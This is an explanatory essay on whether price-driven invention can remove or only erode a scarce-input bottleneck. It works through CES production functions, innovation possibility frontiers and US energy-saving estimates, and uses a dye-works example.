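# Can scarcity-driven invention remove a bottleneck, or only erode it?

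## Bottlenecks, induced innovation, and the difference between eroding and removing

Induced innovation is invention steered by prices. When an input to production (labour, land, fuel, a metal) becomes expensive, firms gain more from using less of it, and inventors have a reason to look for ways to save it. The idea entered economics in the 1930s, and economic historians have since used it to explain why nineteenth-century American manufacturers, who were short of workers, adopted machinery faster than British ones. It matters most when the expensive input is a bottleneck, meaning that its fixed supply limits output however much the other inputs grow. Invention can clearly raise that limit, but whether it can remove it is a separate question that requires a few concepts from the theory of production.

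### How a fixed input caps output

A production function gives the most output obtainable from each combination of inputs. Suppose a dye works receives 100 units of water a year and needs 10 units for each unit of cloth, which is its input requirement. It then makes 10 units of cloth a year. If the owner hires more workers while the water supply stays at 100, the increase in output depends on how far labour can replace water, for example through more careful rinsing or reusing the bath.

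Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* explains it as the percentage change in the ratio of inputs divided by the percentage change in the trade-off between them, which here is the amount of labour that makes up for losing one unit of water. In a competitive market, that trade-off settles at the ratio of the two prices. If water becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to labour, and firms respond by using about 5 per cent less water per worker, the elasticity is about one half. An elasticity of zero means the inputs are used in fixed proportions, so extra workers are useless without extra water, while an infinite elasticity means the two are interchangeable.

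Most calculations of this kind rest on the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought into economics in 1961, as *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) recounts. Let W and L stand for water and labour, each as a multiple of its starting amount, and give the two equal weight. Then

output = starting output × [½·W^ρ + ½·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

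An elasticity below one makes ρ negative, which caps output. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, while the water term stays at ½. Output therefore approaches, but never reaches, (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(1/|ρ|) times its starting level.

With an elasticity of one half, ρ is −1 and the cap is twice the starting output, or 20 units of cloth. Doubling the number of workers raises output from 10 to 13.3. Ten times as many workers raise it to 18.2, and a hundred times as many raise it to 19.8.

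The cap rises steeply as the elasticity nears one. It is 4 times the starting output at an elasticity of two thirds, 32 times at five sixths, and 1,024 times at ten elevenths. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on AI that uses the same formula, reports secondhand that economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps from just under 2 to about 100 times the starting output. An estimate of the elasticity that is good enough for most applied work can therefore leave the cap almost unknown. The cap also depends on the assumption of equal weights. If water starts with a weight of one twentieth instead of one half, an elasticity of one half gives a cap of 20 times the starting output instead of 2.

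When each input earns what its last unit adds to output, that weight equals the input's initial share of total cost or income. As labour grows, the share rises or falls depending on the elasticity. The table shows the dye works after its workforce has grown a hundredfold while its water supply has stayed at 100 units.

| Elasticity | Cloth | Water per unit of cloth | Water's share of income | As labour grows further |
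|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 19.8 | 5.05 | 99% | cloth stays below 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50% | no limit, but no cloth without water |
| 2 | 302.5 | 0.33 | 9% | no limit, and cloth is possible without water |

In the top row, almost all income goes to water, and employing 1 per cent more workers would raise output by about 0.01 per cent. In the bottom row, the works could lose all its water and still make 250 units.

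All of this holds the technique fixed. Invention raises a multiplier on the scarce input. A teaching note from the Minneapolis Fed puts a multiplier on each input in the CES function and treats these multipliers as a matter of units. If the multiplier on water can change over time, it measures how much a unit of water can do, and doubling it doubles the cap. An elasticity below one therefore sets a cap only for a given technique, and whether that cap is permanent depends on whether the multiplier can keep rising.

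### Dear inputs and new techniques

In "Distribution and Economic Progress", a chapter of *The Theory of Wages*, the British economist John Hicks (1932) defined the elasticity of substitution and tied it to invention. He was puzzled that inventions seemed to save labour far more often than capital. He argued that a change in relative prices is "itself a spur to invention, and to invention of a particular kind", the kind that economises on whatever has become expensive. In his account, capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, so inventors looked for ways to use less of it. He called inventions prompted by price changes "induced" and all others "autonomous", and guessed that over the long run autonomous inventions don't favour saving one input over the other.

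In his 1932 account, Hicks counts three responses to an expensive input as substitution. Buyers may move to goods that need little of it, firms may adopt known methods that did not pay at the old prices, or the new prices may prompt a search for new methods. The first two use up a stock of existing possibilities. Hicks reasoned that if capital keeps growing without invention, its better uses fill up and the elasticity must eventually fall. Only the search for new methods can keep it up, and he thought that search had "a progressively harder task as the process goes on", though he also found it conceivable that invention might offset the decline indefinitely.

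Hicks applied this reasoning to British figures. Property's share of home-produced income was about 34 per cent in 1880 and 31 per cent in 1913, while capital had probably grown faster than labour, so the elasticity must have been somewhat below one. Over earlier centuries it must at times have been above one, since property could hardly have taken a third of income in the Middle Ages. Hicks admitted that this was largely guesswork. The reasoning also assumes that autonomous invention was neutral, which nobody had measured. His idea that the elasticity is not fixed, and depends partly on the pace of invention, still stands.

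Hicks's claim is about the direction of invention, whereas H. J. Habakkuk's 1962 thesis about American machinery is that shortage leads to more technical progress overall. Acemoglu (2009), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, showed that scarcity can change the direction of invention without increasing its amount. Under fairly weak conditions, scarcer labour does turn technology against labour, lowering what an extra worker adds. But it brings technical advance only if the new technology itself lowers the value of an extra worker, as can happen when machines take over tasks that people used to do. If the technology makes an extra worker more valuable, a shortage leaves fewer workers to use it with, so inventors do less. Most standard growth models are of that second type, though Acemoglu attributes this largely to the mathematical forms that their builders chose. A high price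 therefore directs inventors towards a bottleneck, but does not guarantee that they will be many or quick.

Time also makes a large difference. Measured elasticities of substitution between capital and labour are usually below one, yet economies have grown steadily while computers and other equipment became far cheaper, which in standard theory requires an elasticity of exactly one. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, reconciles the two by separating the short run from the long run. In his account, each production technique suits a particular mix of inputs. If the mix changes but the technique does not, output suffers badly, so the short-run elasticity is low. Over time, people find techniques that suit the new mix. The long-run elasticity therefore depends on how easily they find them, and little on the properties of any single technique.

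Jones then shows that the quality of new ideas has to follow a Pareto distribution for the long-run figure to be exactly one. In this distribution, the chance of finding an idea better than a given level falls off as a power of that level, so there is always some chance of finding one twice as good as the best so far. This result describes what could happen, and it assumes something close to the point in dispute. If no technique can dye a unit of cloth with less than a certain amount of water, the distribution has to end at that limit. The paper's evidence is also mixed, and Jones concedes that he found no single study of the elasticity especially compelling.

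León-Ledesma and Satchi (2015), in *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share*, reach a similar distinction between the short and long run by a different argument. Because changing techniques is costly, inputs are complements in the short run, while in the long run the elasticity of substitution depends on the shape of the technology frontier. This frontier is closely related to the innovation possibility frontier, the set of best attainable combinations of savings on different inputs for a given research effort. On either account, an elasticity estimated from a few years of data is a poor guide to what several decades of searching for new techniques could do, but this doesn't show that the search will succeed.

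### Three ways a shortage can end up

The dye works is in the hardest position when each technique uses water and labour in fixed proportions, there are always enough workers, and only invention can reduce the need for water. In this example, the water supply stays at 100 units a year, while the water needed per unit of cloth starts at 10 units and halves every decade. We consider two versions, one in which the halving never stops and one in which the requirement cannot fall below a floor of 1 unit.

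| Years | Water per unit, no floor | Cloth | Water per unit, floor of 1 | Cloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 40 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 80 | 1.25 | 80 |
| 40 | 0.625 | 160 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 0.3125 | 320 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.0098 | 10,240 | 1 | 100 |

The right-hand columns show **erosion to a ceiling**. The requirement falls towards a positive minimum, so output stays bounded as long as the supply is fixed. With a supply of 100 and a minimum requirement of 1 per unit of cloth, the works cannot make more than 100 units, however much ingenuity or labour it uses.

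The columns without a floor show **erosion without end**. The water needed per unit of cloth keeps falling toward zero, so output eventually passes any given level. But the works still needs water. After a century it makes 10,240 units of cloth, and losing half the water would cut that to 5,120, just as it would have cut output from 10 to 5 at the start.

**Removal** means that the works can make cloth with no water, or with so little that the supply covers the need at any output the other limits on the business allow. With a dyeing process that used a gas instead of water, for example, the works could carry on even if the water supply fell to zero. If the works could never sell more than 1,000 units of cloth, demand would replace water as the limit on output once the requirement fell below 0.1, which at this rate takes about 67 years.

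So output can grow without limit even if the bottleneck is never removed, as long as the amount of the resource needed per unit of output can keep falling without reaching a minimum. Whether the bottleneck has been removed depends on what would happen if the supply failed, while whether it limits output depends on whether that minimum exists. People who argue over whether an economy can "escape" a scarce resource may be answering different questions.

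The two versions in the table are identical for the first thirty years. An observer with perfect records of that period, showing output up eightfold on a fixed supply, could not tell whether the water requirement had a floor. A floor might be easier to detect than this. If only the part of the requirement above the floor halved each decade, the sequence would run 10, 5.5, 3.25, 2.1, and the slowdown would show early. But a steady past rate of saving does not by itself rule out a floor, and finding out whether there is one requires examining the process that uses the water.

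Erosion can also continue forever and still be slow. Suppose the requirement starts at 10 and falls to 10/2 after one decade, 10/3 after two, and so on. It approaches zero, so output can grow without limit. Yet after a century the works makes only 110 units of cloth, compared with 10,240 if the requirement halves every decade. That is barely more than it makes when the requirement has a floor. Over any period that people plan for, how fast the requirement falls can matter more than the limit it approaches.

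An input's share of income and the amount required per unit of output can move in opposite directions, because the share is the requirement multiplied by the input's price, measured in units of output. In the earlier example of the works with an elasticity of one half and a hundredfold workforce, water per unit of cloth fell from 10 to 5.05, but water's share of income rose from 50 to 99 per cent because its price in cloth nearly quadrupled. If water instead became five times cheaper and the technique stayed the same, its share would drop from 50 to 10 per cent, but the works would need just as much water as before. A small share shows that one more unit of the input would add little, but the business may still be unable to manage without the units it has.

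Shares also change for many reasons. In the American industry figures that Jones assembled, capital's share in agriculture rose from 24.5 per cent in 1960 to 41.5 per cent in 1996, while in motor vehicles it fell from 40.9 to 21.7 per cent. We can't infer the amount of capital per tractor or per car from those shares.

The example applies only to a resource that arrives in a steady flow, like a river. In the lecture notes *Natural resources and economic growth*, Groth (2015) distinguishes such a flow from a finite stock, such as oil, whose yearly use must eventually decline towards zero. If the water supply halved every decade, halving the water requirement at the same pace would only keep output at 10 units, however long the savings continued.

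The example also measures cloth in physical units. Groth thinks permanent exponential growth in physical output is impossible with limited matter and energy, and that the useful question is whether output can keep growing in value through better quality. A floor of 1 unit of water per unit of cloth does not obviously limit the cloth's quality, so whether a floor limits growth depends partly on what we count as output.

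AI research may soon face the same problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that computation for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour, and so a bottleneck on progress. If researchers become abundant but computation for experiments does not, can they invent a way around the shortage?

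## The innovation possibility frontier and what its curvature decides

When inventors have a fixed amount of time and money, saving more of one input means saving less of another. If the owner of a dye works spends the research budget on reusing rinse water, less remains for developing faster vats. The water-saving process may also be slower, so each worker turns out less cloth. The innovation possibility frontier describes this trade-off. Its shape determines how far invention can raise the cap that a scarce input puts on output, and whether it can remove the cap.

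### Rates and levels

Charles Kennedy introduced the frontier in 1964. According to Thirtle and Ruttan (1986), in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*, one of his aims was to explain why labour and capital each receive a roughly constant share of income. His frontier shows the trade-off between how fast the labour needed per unit of output falls and how fast the capital needed falls. Each further gain in one means giving up more of the other. Firms choose the point that cuts their unit cost fastest, so they weight each saving by the input's share of cost. If labour makes up 70 per cent of cost, a 1 per cent saving on labour is worth as much to a firm as a 2.3 per cent saving on capital. Paul Samuelson in 1965, and Emmanuel Drandakis and Edmund Phelps in 1966, built the frontier into the standard model of economic growth.

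A frontier over rates of improvement sets no minimum for how much of an input production requires. If a firm can cut its labour requirement by 2 per cent this year, and the frontier stays where it is, the firm can do the same every year for ever. To find out whether a minimum exists, economists need a frontier over levels, which shows how efficient each input can become with a given research effort. Syed Ahmad drew one in 1966. Christian (1993), in *The Simple Microeconomics of Induced Innovation*, describes it as the set of input combinations per unit of output that fixed research resources can reach.

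### The best technique for a given mix of inputs

Let E stand for the scarce input, such as the water at the dye works, and K for the input that keeps growing, such as its labour. Each has its own multiplier, A for K and B for E. Output is then

Y = [(A·K)^ρ + (B·E)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero.

This is the CES function again, and ρ describes how readily K replaces E while the technique stays the same. The firm can also change the technique, by choosing any A and B on the frontier

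A^ω + B^ω = 1, with ω above ρ.

Francesco Caselli and Wilbur John Coleman used a frontier of this form in 2006. The number ω sets its curvature. At ω = 1, the frontier is a straight line, and each 0.1 increase in B lowers A by 0.1.

Finding the best technique takes three steps.

1. When the firm moves along the frontier, A^ω falls by exactly as much as B^ω rises, or the reverse. At the best point, a small move in either direction gains nothing. That requires (A·K)^ρ / A^ω = (B·E)^ρ / B^ω.
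2. The two numerators add up to Y^ρ and the two denominators add up to 1. When two ratios are equal, the ratio of their sums has the same value, so each of them equals Y^ρ. Solving for A and B gives A^ω = (K/Y)^ρ\* and B^ω = (E/Y)^ρ\*, where 1/ρ\* = 1/ρ − 1/ω.
3. The left-hand sides add up to 1. Adding the right-hand sides and rearranging gives Y = [K^ρ\* + E^ρ\*]^(1/ρ\*).

So output is still a CES function of K and E, but with ρ\* in place of ρ. As K grows relative to E, the firm moves to techniques with a higher B and a lower A. This is the shift Hicks described, towards saving the scarce input. The first step requires ω to lie above ρ. If ω were below ρ, the balance point would be the worst choice on the frontier, and the firm would do better at one end of the frontier.

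### Five cases

The table shows this for ρ = −1, which means an elasticity of one half for any single technique. K and E start equal, and E then stays fixed. Output is given as a multiple of its starting level. The values of ω are illustrative, chosen to span the possible outcomes rather than taken from data.

| Frontier | Long-run elasticity | Output after K grows 100-fold | Ceiling on output | Is E still necessary? |
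|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (technique fixed) | ½ | 2.0 | 2 | yes |
| ω = 1 | ⅔ | 3.3 | 4 | yes |
| ω = 0.25 | ⅚ | 6.0 | 32 | yes |
| ω near 0 (log-linear) | 1 | 10 | none | yes |
| ω = −0.25 | 1½ | 22.4 | none | no |

The ceilings depend on how far B can rise. With ρ below zero, output can never exceed B × E, and more K only brings it closer to that amount. Output starts at half of B × E, so if B cannot change, output can at most double. At ω = 1, B starts at ½ and can rise to at most 1, which it reaches when the firm gives up A entirely. This allows a second doubling, so the ceiling is 4 times starting output. At ω = 0.25, B starts at 1/16 and can rise sixteenfold to the same maximum of 1, so the ceiling is 2 × 16 = 32 times starting output.

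As ω approaches zero, the frontier becomes A × B = constant, once the units are rescaled to keep the starting point in place. Economists call it log-linear because it is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling B always halves A. B has no maximum, so output has no ceiling. The long-run production function is Cobb-Douglas, which is the CES function with an elasticity of one. But A approaches zero as B grows. If the supply of E failed, no technique would help, because the firm would need an enormous B, which would make its other input nearly useless.

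The last row (ω = −0.25) differs because A never falls below 1. A and B both start at 16, and B can rise without limit while A falls towards 1. Here ρ\* = ⅓, and the firm can produce without E. If E disappeared at the start, output would fall to one eighth of its initial level. If K then grew a hundredfold, output would rise to 12.5 times its initial level, still without E. Invention therefore removes the bottleneck completely, even though no single technique along the way can work without E.

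Whether invention can remove the bottleneck therefore depends on two properties of the frontier. If B has a maximum, invention can erode the bottleneck only up to a limit. If B has no maximum but raising it drives A to zero, invention can keep eroding the bottleneck indefinitely, but E remains necessary. If B can rise without limit while A stays above some positive level, E is dispensable. León-Ledesma and Satchi draw the same distinctions for frontiers of any shape, calling a frontier "strongly bounded" if neither multiplier can become infinite, and "weakly bounded" if neither can become infinite while the other stays above zero.

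The ceilings are a poor guide to output over the range of K that a firm or an economy covers. At the starting point, a 1 per cent increase in K raises output by about 0.5 per cent in every row. After a tenfold increase in K, output has grown 2.8-fold at ω = 0.25, where the ceiling is 32, and 3.2-fold on the log-linear frontier, which has no ceiling. K would have to grow almost 14,000-fold for output to reach half that ceiling. It would be hard to tell the two frontiers apart with data from an economy in which K has grown tenfold, and for most practical purposes the difference might not matter.

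Escaping the cap also takes a lot of K. On the log-linear frontier, a hundredfold increase in K increases output only tenfold, so each unit of output takes ten times as much K. That is acceptable when K is nearly free. If K is also expensive, this kind of growth soon stops being worthwhile, and the economy depends on research that pushes the whole frontier outward. Such research raises A and B together, and every ceiling in the table rises in the same proportion.

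### What economists know about the shape

León-Ledesma and Satchi plot the frontier on logarithmic axes and show that, whatever its shape, the slope at the firm's chosen point determines the inputs' shares of income and the curvature there determines the long-run elasticity. When the inputs are complements within each technique, a straight frontier gives a long-run elasticity of one, a frontier that bulges outward gives less than one, and a frontier that bends inward gives more than one. Their formula reproduces the elasticities in the table and also limits how far the frontier can bend inward. With ρ = −1, K and E become perfect substitutes at ω = −0.5, and beyond that point a firm buying inputs at market prices would use only one of them.

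However, a frontier's curvature at one point does not determine its curvature far away. León-Ledesma and Satchi prove that if a frontier bends inward but is still weakly bounded, it must straighten towards its ends, provided that its curvature converges there, so the long-run elasticity falls back to one. An economy on such a frontier could show an elasticity above one for a long time, which would wrongly suggest that the scarce input is dispensable. Similarly, if a frontier is log-linear over the range that firms have explored and then stops at some maximum B, the elasticity measured in that range would be exactly one, but output would still have a ceiling.

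There is little evidence on actual frontiers. Caselli and Coleman used cross-country data to estimate a separate frontier for each of three income groups, but their inputs were skilled and unskilled labour. According to León-Ledesma and Satchi, the data clearly suggest that these two replace each other readily even within a given technique. If so, neither can be a bottleneck, and we can learn nothing from these estimates about inputs that are hard to replace.

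For capital and labour, the usual choice is the log-linear frontier. In *Appropriate Technology and Balanced Growth*, Leon-Ledesma and Satchi (2019) show that it yields a Cobb-Douglas function in the long run, with a lower elasticity in the short run. The main argument for this frontier is that income shares have been far more stable over decades than over business cycles. In the 2015 version of the paper, they call the frontier's shape an empirical matter but leave estimating it from data to future research. They also note a dispute over whether capital's share has been rising. A rise would point to an elasticity above one.

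Economists chose a log-linear shape for the innovation possibility frontier because it fits the stability of income shares, and nobody has traced the frontier directly. Even a secure result for capital and labour would not carry over to an input such as water or fuel.

### Would the search for ideas produce such a frontier?

In *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, Jones (2005) gives a reason to expect the log-linear shape that does not start from income shares. He treats each idea as a technique with its own A and B, drawn at random. If A and B come from independent Pareto distributions, the long-run production function is Cobb-Douglas.

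A rough calculation shows why. If inventors have found N ideas and the distributions are Pareto, each idea beats a given level of A with probability A^(−α) and a given level of B with probability B^(−β), for some positive α and β. The expected number of ideas that beat both levels is therefore N × A^(−α) × B^(−β). The frontier lies roughly where this number is one, because the inventors probably have no ideas beyond it. This gives A^α × B^β = N, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

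The result depends on the tail of the distribution, which determines how common extremely good ideas are. If the tail is thin, so that the chance of exceeding a level falls exponentially, as e^(−A) and e^(−B), the same reasoning gives A + B = ln N. This is the straight frontier in the table's second row, with ln N in place of 1, and it caps output for a given stock of ideas. A Weibull distribution, where the chance is e^(−A^ω), gives A^ω + B^ω = ln N, which is Caselli and Coleman's form with a positive ω. León-Ledesma and Satchi report that Jakub Growiec showed in 2013 how Weibull distributions can lead to a CES function in the long run.

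Even with a Pareto tail, some idea in a finite stock has the highest B. If K kept growing while the stock stayed the same, output would eventually reach a ceiling set by that idea. The tail determines how fast this ceiling rises as inventors find more ideas. The table gives the level of B that one idea in N exceeds for three example distributions.

| Distribution of B | 1,000 ideas | 1,000,000 ideas |
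|---|---|---|
| Pareto, starting at 1, with β = 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Even spread from 0 to 10 | 9.99 | 9.99999 |

A thousandfold increase in ideas raises the best B about thirtyfold with the Pareto tail, but only doubles it with the exponential tail. In the exponential case, the best B can still grow without limit, but each further step requires multiplying the number of ideas again. In the bounded case, the first thousand ideas come within a tenth of a per cent of the best possible B, so more searching is nearly pointless.

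Jones infers the Pareto tail from past growth. Samuel Kortum had shown that models in which growth comes from searching for ideas need Pareto distributions to produce steady growth, and the rich economies have grown fairly steadily for a long time. This is evidence that good ideas have followed something like a Pareto distribution as far as inventors have looked, but it doesn't establish how ideas better than any yet found are distributed. The argument also concerns the economy as a whole. An economy can grow steadily even if there is a hard limit on how little of one particular input a process can use, because growth may come from elsewhere.

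Jones also assumes that an idea's A and B are independent. Growiec (2006) let them be related and derived a wider class of production functions that includes both the Cobb-Douglas and the CES. Jones's result then holds only in the special case where the two are unrelated. In practice they will often be related. A dyeing process that runs at a lower temperature, for example, may need less water and more time. Jones's model is best read as one set of conditions that would produce endless erosion, and whether those conditions hold for a given input remains open.

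### Does the frontier explain anything?

Samuelson, who had helped put the frontier into growth theory, also doubted it. According to Christian, Samuelson and William Nordhaus objected that Kennedy had replaced one unexplained object with another. Earlier theory took the set of known techniques as given. Kennedy's theory explained which techniques firms would develop, but took as given the set they could choose from. Thirtle and Ruttan cite the philosopher Jon Elster's complaint that Kennedy "invokes maximisation without a maximiser", since he does not say how a firm finds the frontier or the best point on it.

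Nordhaus went further in 1973 by criticising Kennedy's assumption that the savings available next year do not depend on the savings already made. Binswanger (1974), in *A Microeconomic Approach to Induced Innovation*, summarises Nordhaus's point as saying that the innovation process then has no memory. Nordhaus instead supposed that A and B have limiting values, and that progress becomes harder as they approach them. He found that growth with constant income shares is then possible only if the general drift of technology always happens to raise the efficiency of labour alone. Older growth models had assumed this, and Kennedy had hoped to explain it. The stable shares that made the frontier attractive therefore depended on leaving out such limits.

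Binswanger, an agricultural economist, replied with a model of research itself. A firm planning a new plant can buy an existing design or pay for research that reduces the labour and capital the plant will need. One line of research mainly saves labour and the other mainly saves capital, and both have diminishing returns. The firm spends on each until the last dollar of research saves one dollar of cost. The model does not have to assume an innovation possibility frontier, and in it even the best firms stop short of what Binswanger calls the "scientific frontier", where further research would yield nothing. A slowdown in savings may therefore mean that the input is close to its floor, or only that further research would cost more than it saves.

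Binswanger found that his model could produce Kennedy's frontier only if research costs and the research budget stayed constant, the budget limit covered research but not investment in plant, and past savings had no effect on the payoff to further research. He thought the last condition absurd, because "research uses up its own pay-offs", and concluded that economists should abandon the frontier. His argument applies to a frontier over rates, but not to one over levels for a single period and research budget, and he regarded Ahmad's version as a special case of his own model.

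One of Binswanger's numerical examples shows how costly research can affect a shortage. In it, each line of research reduces the use of its main input twice as much as the use of the other input, and labour becomes steadily more expensive while the cost of capital stays the same.

| Labour cost (capital = 1) | Cut in labour per unit | Cut in capital per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2 | 61% | 59% |
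| 4 | 70% | 68% |
| 6 | 72% | 71% |

Binswanger used the example to show that more expensive labour does not necessarily push invention further towards saving labour. The gap between the two columns opens when labour cost first doubles, then narrows because the labour-saving line of research runs into diminishing returns sooner. However expensive labour becomes, his payoff function never allows labour per unit of output to fall by more than 75 per cent. With a fixed workforce, output could therefore not exceed four times its level before the research. This limit comes from the function he chose. Diminishing returns alone do not imply a limit this tight, since a function whose total savings approached 100 per cent would also have diminishing returns but would set no minimum above zero on labour per unit of output.

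Christian extended the model to any number of inputs and to lines of research that affect one another. He proved that when an input's price rises, a firm always ends up using less of it per unit of output, provided that research can affect its use and that returns diminish. Binswanger's example is consistent with this result, since the cut in labour grows in every row even while the gap shrinks. The proof establishes the direction of the response but not how far the saving can go.

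In Acemoglu's model, technology also has a cost, and the outcome depends on who supplies it. Competing firms that each choose and pay for their own technology already use the best one for their current mix of inputs. If a shortage moves them to a slightly different technology, net output at the old mix does not rise. It can rise only if the original choice was not the best for the economy as a whole, either because one firm's technology benefits others or because specialised inventors sell it.

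The same is true in the five-case illustration. At ω = 1, the technique that suits a hundredfold increase in K would yield only a third of the starting output if the firm used it before K increased. Moving along the frontier helps only because the mix of inputs has changed.

Both replies answer the charge that nobody chooses or pays for invention in Kennedy's theory, but they answer the other charge only partly. Binswanger still assumes a payoff function for research, and Acemoglu assumes a set of possible technologies and their costs. Binswanger acknowledged this, calling the specification of innovation possibilities "the crucial problem". The outcome for a bottleneck depends on whether B has a maximum. That maximum has to be derived from the particular process that uses the scarce input and from how the payoff to research on it changes as the savings accumulate, because a model of firms'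 incentives cannot provide it.

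## Invention directed year after year: the case of energy

Fossil energy is one scarce input for which economists have estimated an innovation possibility frontier from data. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, asked how far invention in the United States could make up for a dwindling supply of fuel. Like Kennedy's, their frontier describes possible rates of improvement, and it stays the same every year. In their model, invention can keep reducing the energy needed per unit of output indefinitely, but production always requires some energy.

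### Inferring energy-saving technology from prices

No statistical office records how good an economy's technology is at saving energy, so Hassler and colleagues infer it. They treat US output Y as a CES function of two inputs. One is fossil energy E, an index of oil, coal and natural gas, and the other is a bundle of capital and labour. Each input again has a multiplier, A for the bundle and B for energy. If buyers pay for energy what its last unit adds to output, then

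energy's share of income = γ × (B·E/Y)^((ε−1)/ε),

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between energy and the bundle, and γ is a constant that does not affect growth rates. Solving for B gives

B = (Y/E) × (γ / energy's share)^(ε/(1−ε)).

Output, energy use and the energy share all come from published statistics, so a value for ε is enough to calculate B.

The US data suggest an ε close to zero. Energy's share of output was about 3 per cent in 1949 and drifted down until the first oil shock in 1973. It then rose sharply, fell steeply after 1981 and rose again from the late 1990s. The price of fuel followed almost the same path. If firms could easily have replaced energy at short notice, they would have bought much less of it when the price jumped, and the share would have moved less.

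The formula for B gives another reason to think ε is low. With ε at 0.02, a doubling of the energy share lowers the inferred B by only 1.4 per cent. With ε at 0.5, the same doubling would halve B, but energy-saving technology rarely gets worse so suddenly. When Hassler and colleagues later estimated ε together with the rest of their model, they got about 0.05 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another.

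At such a low ε, B is almost the same as output per unit of fossil energy. Hassler and colleagues found that B grew by 0.1 per cent a year from 1949 to 1973 and by 2.54 per cent a year from 1973 to 2009. Over 36 years, the later rate cuts the fuel needed per unit of output by about 60 per cent. Growth in A averaged 1.28 per cent a year over the whole period and slowed when growth in B sped up. They conclude that research moved towards energy once energy became expensive. The near-zero growth in B before 1973 fits this, since it suggests that energy saving hardly happens without a price incentive.

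The break in 1973 could also reflect the growth of services, which generally need less energy per dollar of output than manufacturing. Hassler and colleagues repeated the calculation for manufacturing alone and found a similar but less pronounced break. The shift to services therefore can't be the whole explanation, although shifts within manufacturing, such as from steel to electronics, could still have contributed. Their model doesn't try to separate a move towards products that need less energy from a technical improvement such as a better furnace. Both raise B, so B is a poor guide to what any single process can achieve.

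B also rises when a nuclear plant replaces a coal plant, even if no energy is saved, because the energy series covers only fossil fuels. This effect cannot be very large. According to *Technology and Energy Substitution* (Çakır Melek and Orak, 2023), fossil fuels still supplied 80 per cent of US primary energy in 2019, the same share as a decade earlier. Even if they had supplied all of it in 1973, the switch to other sources would have raised B by a factor of 1.25, compared with a total rise by a factor of about 2.5.

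Çakır Melek and Orak also offer a different explanation of the energy data. They separate equipment from buildings and skilled from unskilled labour, and they let the elasticity of substitution between equipment and energy change over time, finding that it has risen considerably since the mid-1970s. Once they allow for this, input quantities account for most of the movement in energy's share between 1963 and 2019, when the US stock of equipment grew about 80-fold. Some of the apparent energy-saving progress may therefore be firms using more equipment in place of energy.

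The two explanations overlap, because an elasticity that rises after an oil shock may itself reflect new technology. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because if the savings came largely from adding equipment, they will continue only while the equipment stock grows faster than energy use.

### With and without directed research

Hassler and colleagues prove three theorems about the long-run share of energy in economies where fuel comes from a finite stock. The first assumes that A and B grow at rates set outside the model and that ε is below one. Because the stock is finite, fuel use must eventually decline, and in the version used for their projections it falls by 1.5 per cent a year in the long run. B has to grow fast enough to offset that decline and keep up with the bundle of capital and labour.

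If A grows at its average rate of 1.28 per cent, and capital accumulates alongside it, the bundle's contribution to output grows by about 1.8 per cent a year. B must then grow by about 3.4 per cent a year. The table applies the theorem to four growth rates of B, using the paper's values for the other parameters.

| Growth of B per year | Long-run growth of output | Energy's share tends to |
|---|---|---|
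| 0.1% (the 1949–1973 rate) | −1.4% | 100% |
| 2.54% (the 1973–2009 rate) | 1.0% | 100% |
| 3.4% | 1.8% | a constant between 0 and 100% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 0 |

Only the exact rate in the third row keeps both shares positive, and the constant then depends on where the economy started. Neither historical rate is high enough. In the second row, output still grows forever, even though almost all income goes to energy. Energy is the bottleneck in that economy, and output grows at the rate of savings minus the rate at which fuel use declines.

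The second theorem lets research respond. The economy has a fixed amount of research, and moving some of it from capital and labour to energy slows A and speeds up B. Suppose energy's share is rising. Each per cent saved on energy is then worth more, so research moves towards energy and B grows faster. Because ε is below one, this stops the share from rising. In the long run, the share satisfies

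(1 − energy's share) / energy's share = percentage gain in B's growth factor / percentage loss in A's growth factor,

where the growth factor is one plus the growth rate. This is Kennedy's rule of weighting each saving by the input's share of cost. For the US economy, Hassler and colleagues put the right-hand side at 13.7, which means that slowing A's growth by 0.1 percentage points speeds up B's by about 1.4 points. Energy's share is then 1/(13.7 + 1), or 6.8 per cent. Neither ε nor the amount of fuel left in the ground appears in the formula.

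By the third theorem, this balanced outcome is the only possible long-run path with constant growth rates if ε is below one and research can move B's growth far enough in both directions. B must grow faster than balance requires when all research goes into energy, and slower when none does. Under these conditions, research brings about the exact growth rates that would otherwise be a coincidence.

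On the projected long-run path, A grows by 1.35 per cent a year and B by 3.49 per cent. Consumption grows by 1.94 per cent a year, slightly more slowly than in the past, while fuel use falls. If research could not respond to energy scarcity, energy's share would go to 100 per cent instead of 6.8 per cent. The economy approaches this path slowly. In an example that starts in 2015, fossil fuel use rises for 17 years before falling.

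The figure of 6.8 per cent is less certain than the direction of the result. When Hassler and colleagues estimated the trade-off from slower movements in the two growth rates, they found that energy saving required giving up more of the other kind of growth, and the long-run share came to around 14 per cent. They describe roughly 7 per cent as a lower bound and think the share could exceed 10 per cent.

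All these figures come from the working paper. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson call the long-run share "modest" in the abstract of the journal version, *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (2021), but give no number there. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), by the same economists, reuses the journal version's parameter values in a model of the world economy. With those values, the share formula gives about 7 per cent, which is close to the working paper's figure.

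### The same trade-off at every level of efficiency

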